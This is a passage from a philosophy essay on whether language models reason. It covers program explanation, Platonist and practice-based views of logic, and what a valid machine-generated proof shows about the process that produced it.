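Training doesn't guarantee validity, though. Rewards for correct answers can reinforce flawed traces, and training doesn't penalize a habit that fails only in cases outside the training data. But training can produce a process that reliably follows valid rules over some range of problems. If "reasoning" is the name of that process, it isn't idle, because it produces the tokens. The by-product argument applied the name to the match between the process and logic. That match doesn't produce tokens, but this doesn't show that the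 process is idle.

### Explaining an event without causing it

The match with logic may also help explain things, even if it causes nothing. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give the example of a sealed flask that cracks because the water inside it is boiling. Particular molecules hit the glass and start the crack, but the boiling more or less guaranteed that some molecules or other would do so. We learn this from "the water was boiling" and not from the paths of the molecules. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that certain things happen while the electronics causes them.

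In the same way, the fact that 36 + 59 = 95 helps explain why an abacus, a schoolchild and a language model all give the answer 95. Beads, neurons and weights have little in common, and a separate causal explanation for each would make their agreement look like a coincidence.

The two cases differ, however, because boiling water in a sealed flask is enough to make a crack likely, while the sum of 36 and 59 doesn't make any answer likely by itself. The sum is 95 even when a badly trained model outputs 85. The arithmetic explains a model's answer only together with the fact that the model is organised so that its outputs match sums.

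Researchers can check whether a model is organised in this way. They can't change logic, but they can change the premises so that the conclusion no longer follows. If the premises say only that the card's number is even, a model that tracks validity should stop concluding that it is a multiple of 4. If a model still concludes this, we shouldn't explain its correct answers on other cards by saying that they followed from the premises. So a Platonist can agree that logical relations cause nothing and still hold that they help to explain some models' answers and not others.

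### Reasoning as a practice

The by-product argument also fails if Platonism is false. "The conclusion follows" may express a rule of a human practice rather than describe a relation in another realm. The rule is that anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has made a mistake. People teach such rules, use them to correct one another and change their minds as a result, so following them has ordinary causes and effects.

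Rousse reads even Frege this way, taking his talk of a third realm to mark a difference between two things people do with language. You can contradict my assertion that a tree is over there, but your contented sigh after a meal doesn't contradict my groan of discomfort. Burge disagrees, because Frege never qualified his claims about abstract objects in this way. The Platonist reading of Frege is more common, though Kamangar (2021) finds that it leaves unclear how thoughts relate to people's actual thinking.

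The usual objection to the practice view is that it makes logic depend on us. Feser says that the argument from wet streets to rain would stay invalid even if every logician accepted it. A defender of the practice view can agree, because the argument would still be invalid by our present rules, and logicians who accepted it would be using "if" in a new sense. But Frege made a stronger claim, that Pythagoras's theorem would be true even if there had never been any rules or people, and many mathematicians agree.

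Giving up Platonism leaves open whether models reason. On the practice view, that depends on what it takes to participate in the practice of reasoning. A model can correct an error when a user points it out, but it doesn't usually hold others to the rules unless asked.

### A valid proof without a reasoner

For a Platonist, a machine's proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whoever or whatever wrote it. If a program that prints random strings of symbols happened to print a correct proof of a new theorem, the proof would be valid even though no reasoning produced it. Conversely, a mathematician can reason carefully for a year and still publish a proof with a mistake in it. As Ross says, adding incorrectly is very different from doing something else, such as guessing.

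Someone who accepts the unit distance proof can consistently say that the model reasoned, that it didn't, or that there is no fact about whether it did. Even the claim that a chatbot's words are meaningless needn't cast doubt on the theorem, because mathematicians who understand the symbols can read them as propositions and check whether the last one follows from the others.

A long and original proof is too unlikely to be luck, so it is good evidence that some organised process produced it. But an organised process may not satisfy every account of reasoning. Boghossian's taking condition, for instance, requires the model to have taken the premises to support the conclusion. Checking that every line of the proof is correct can't establish that it did.
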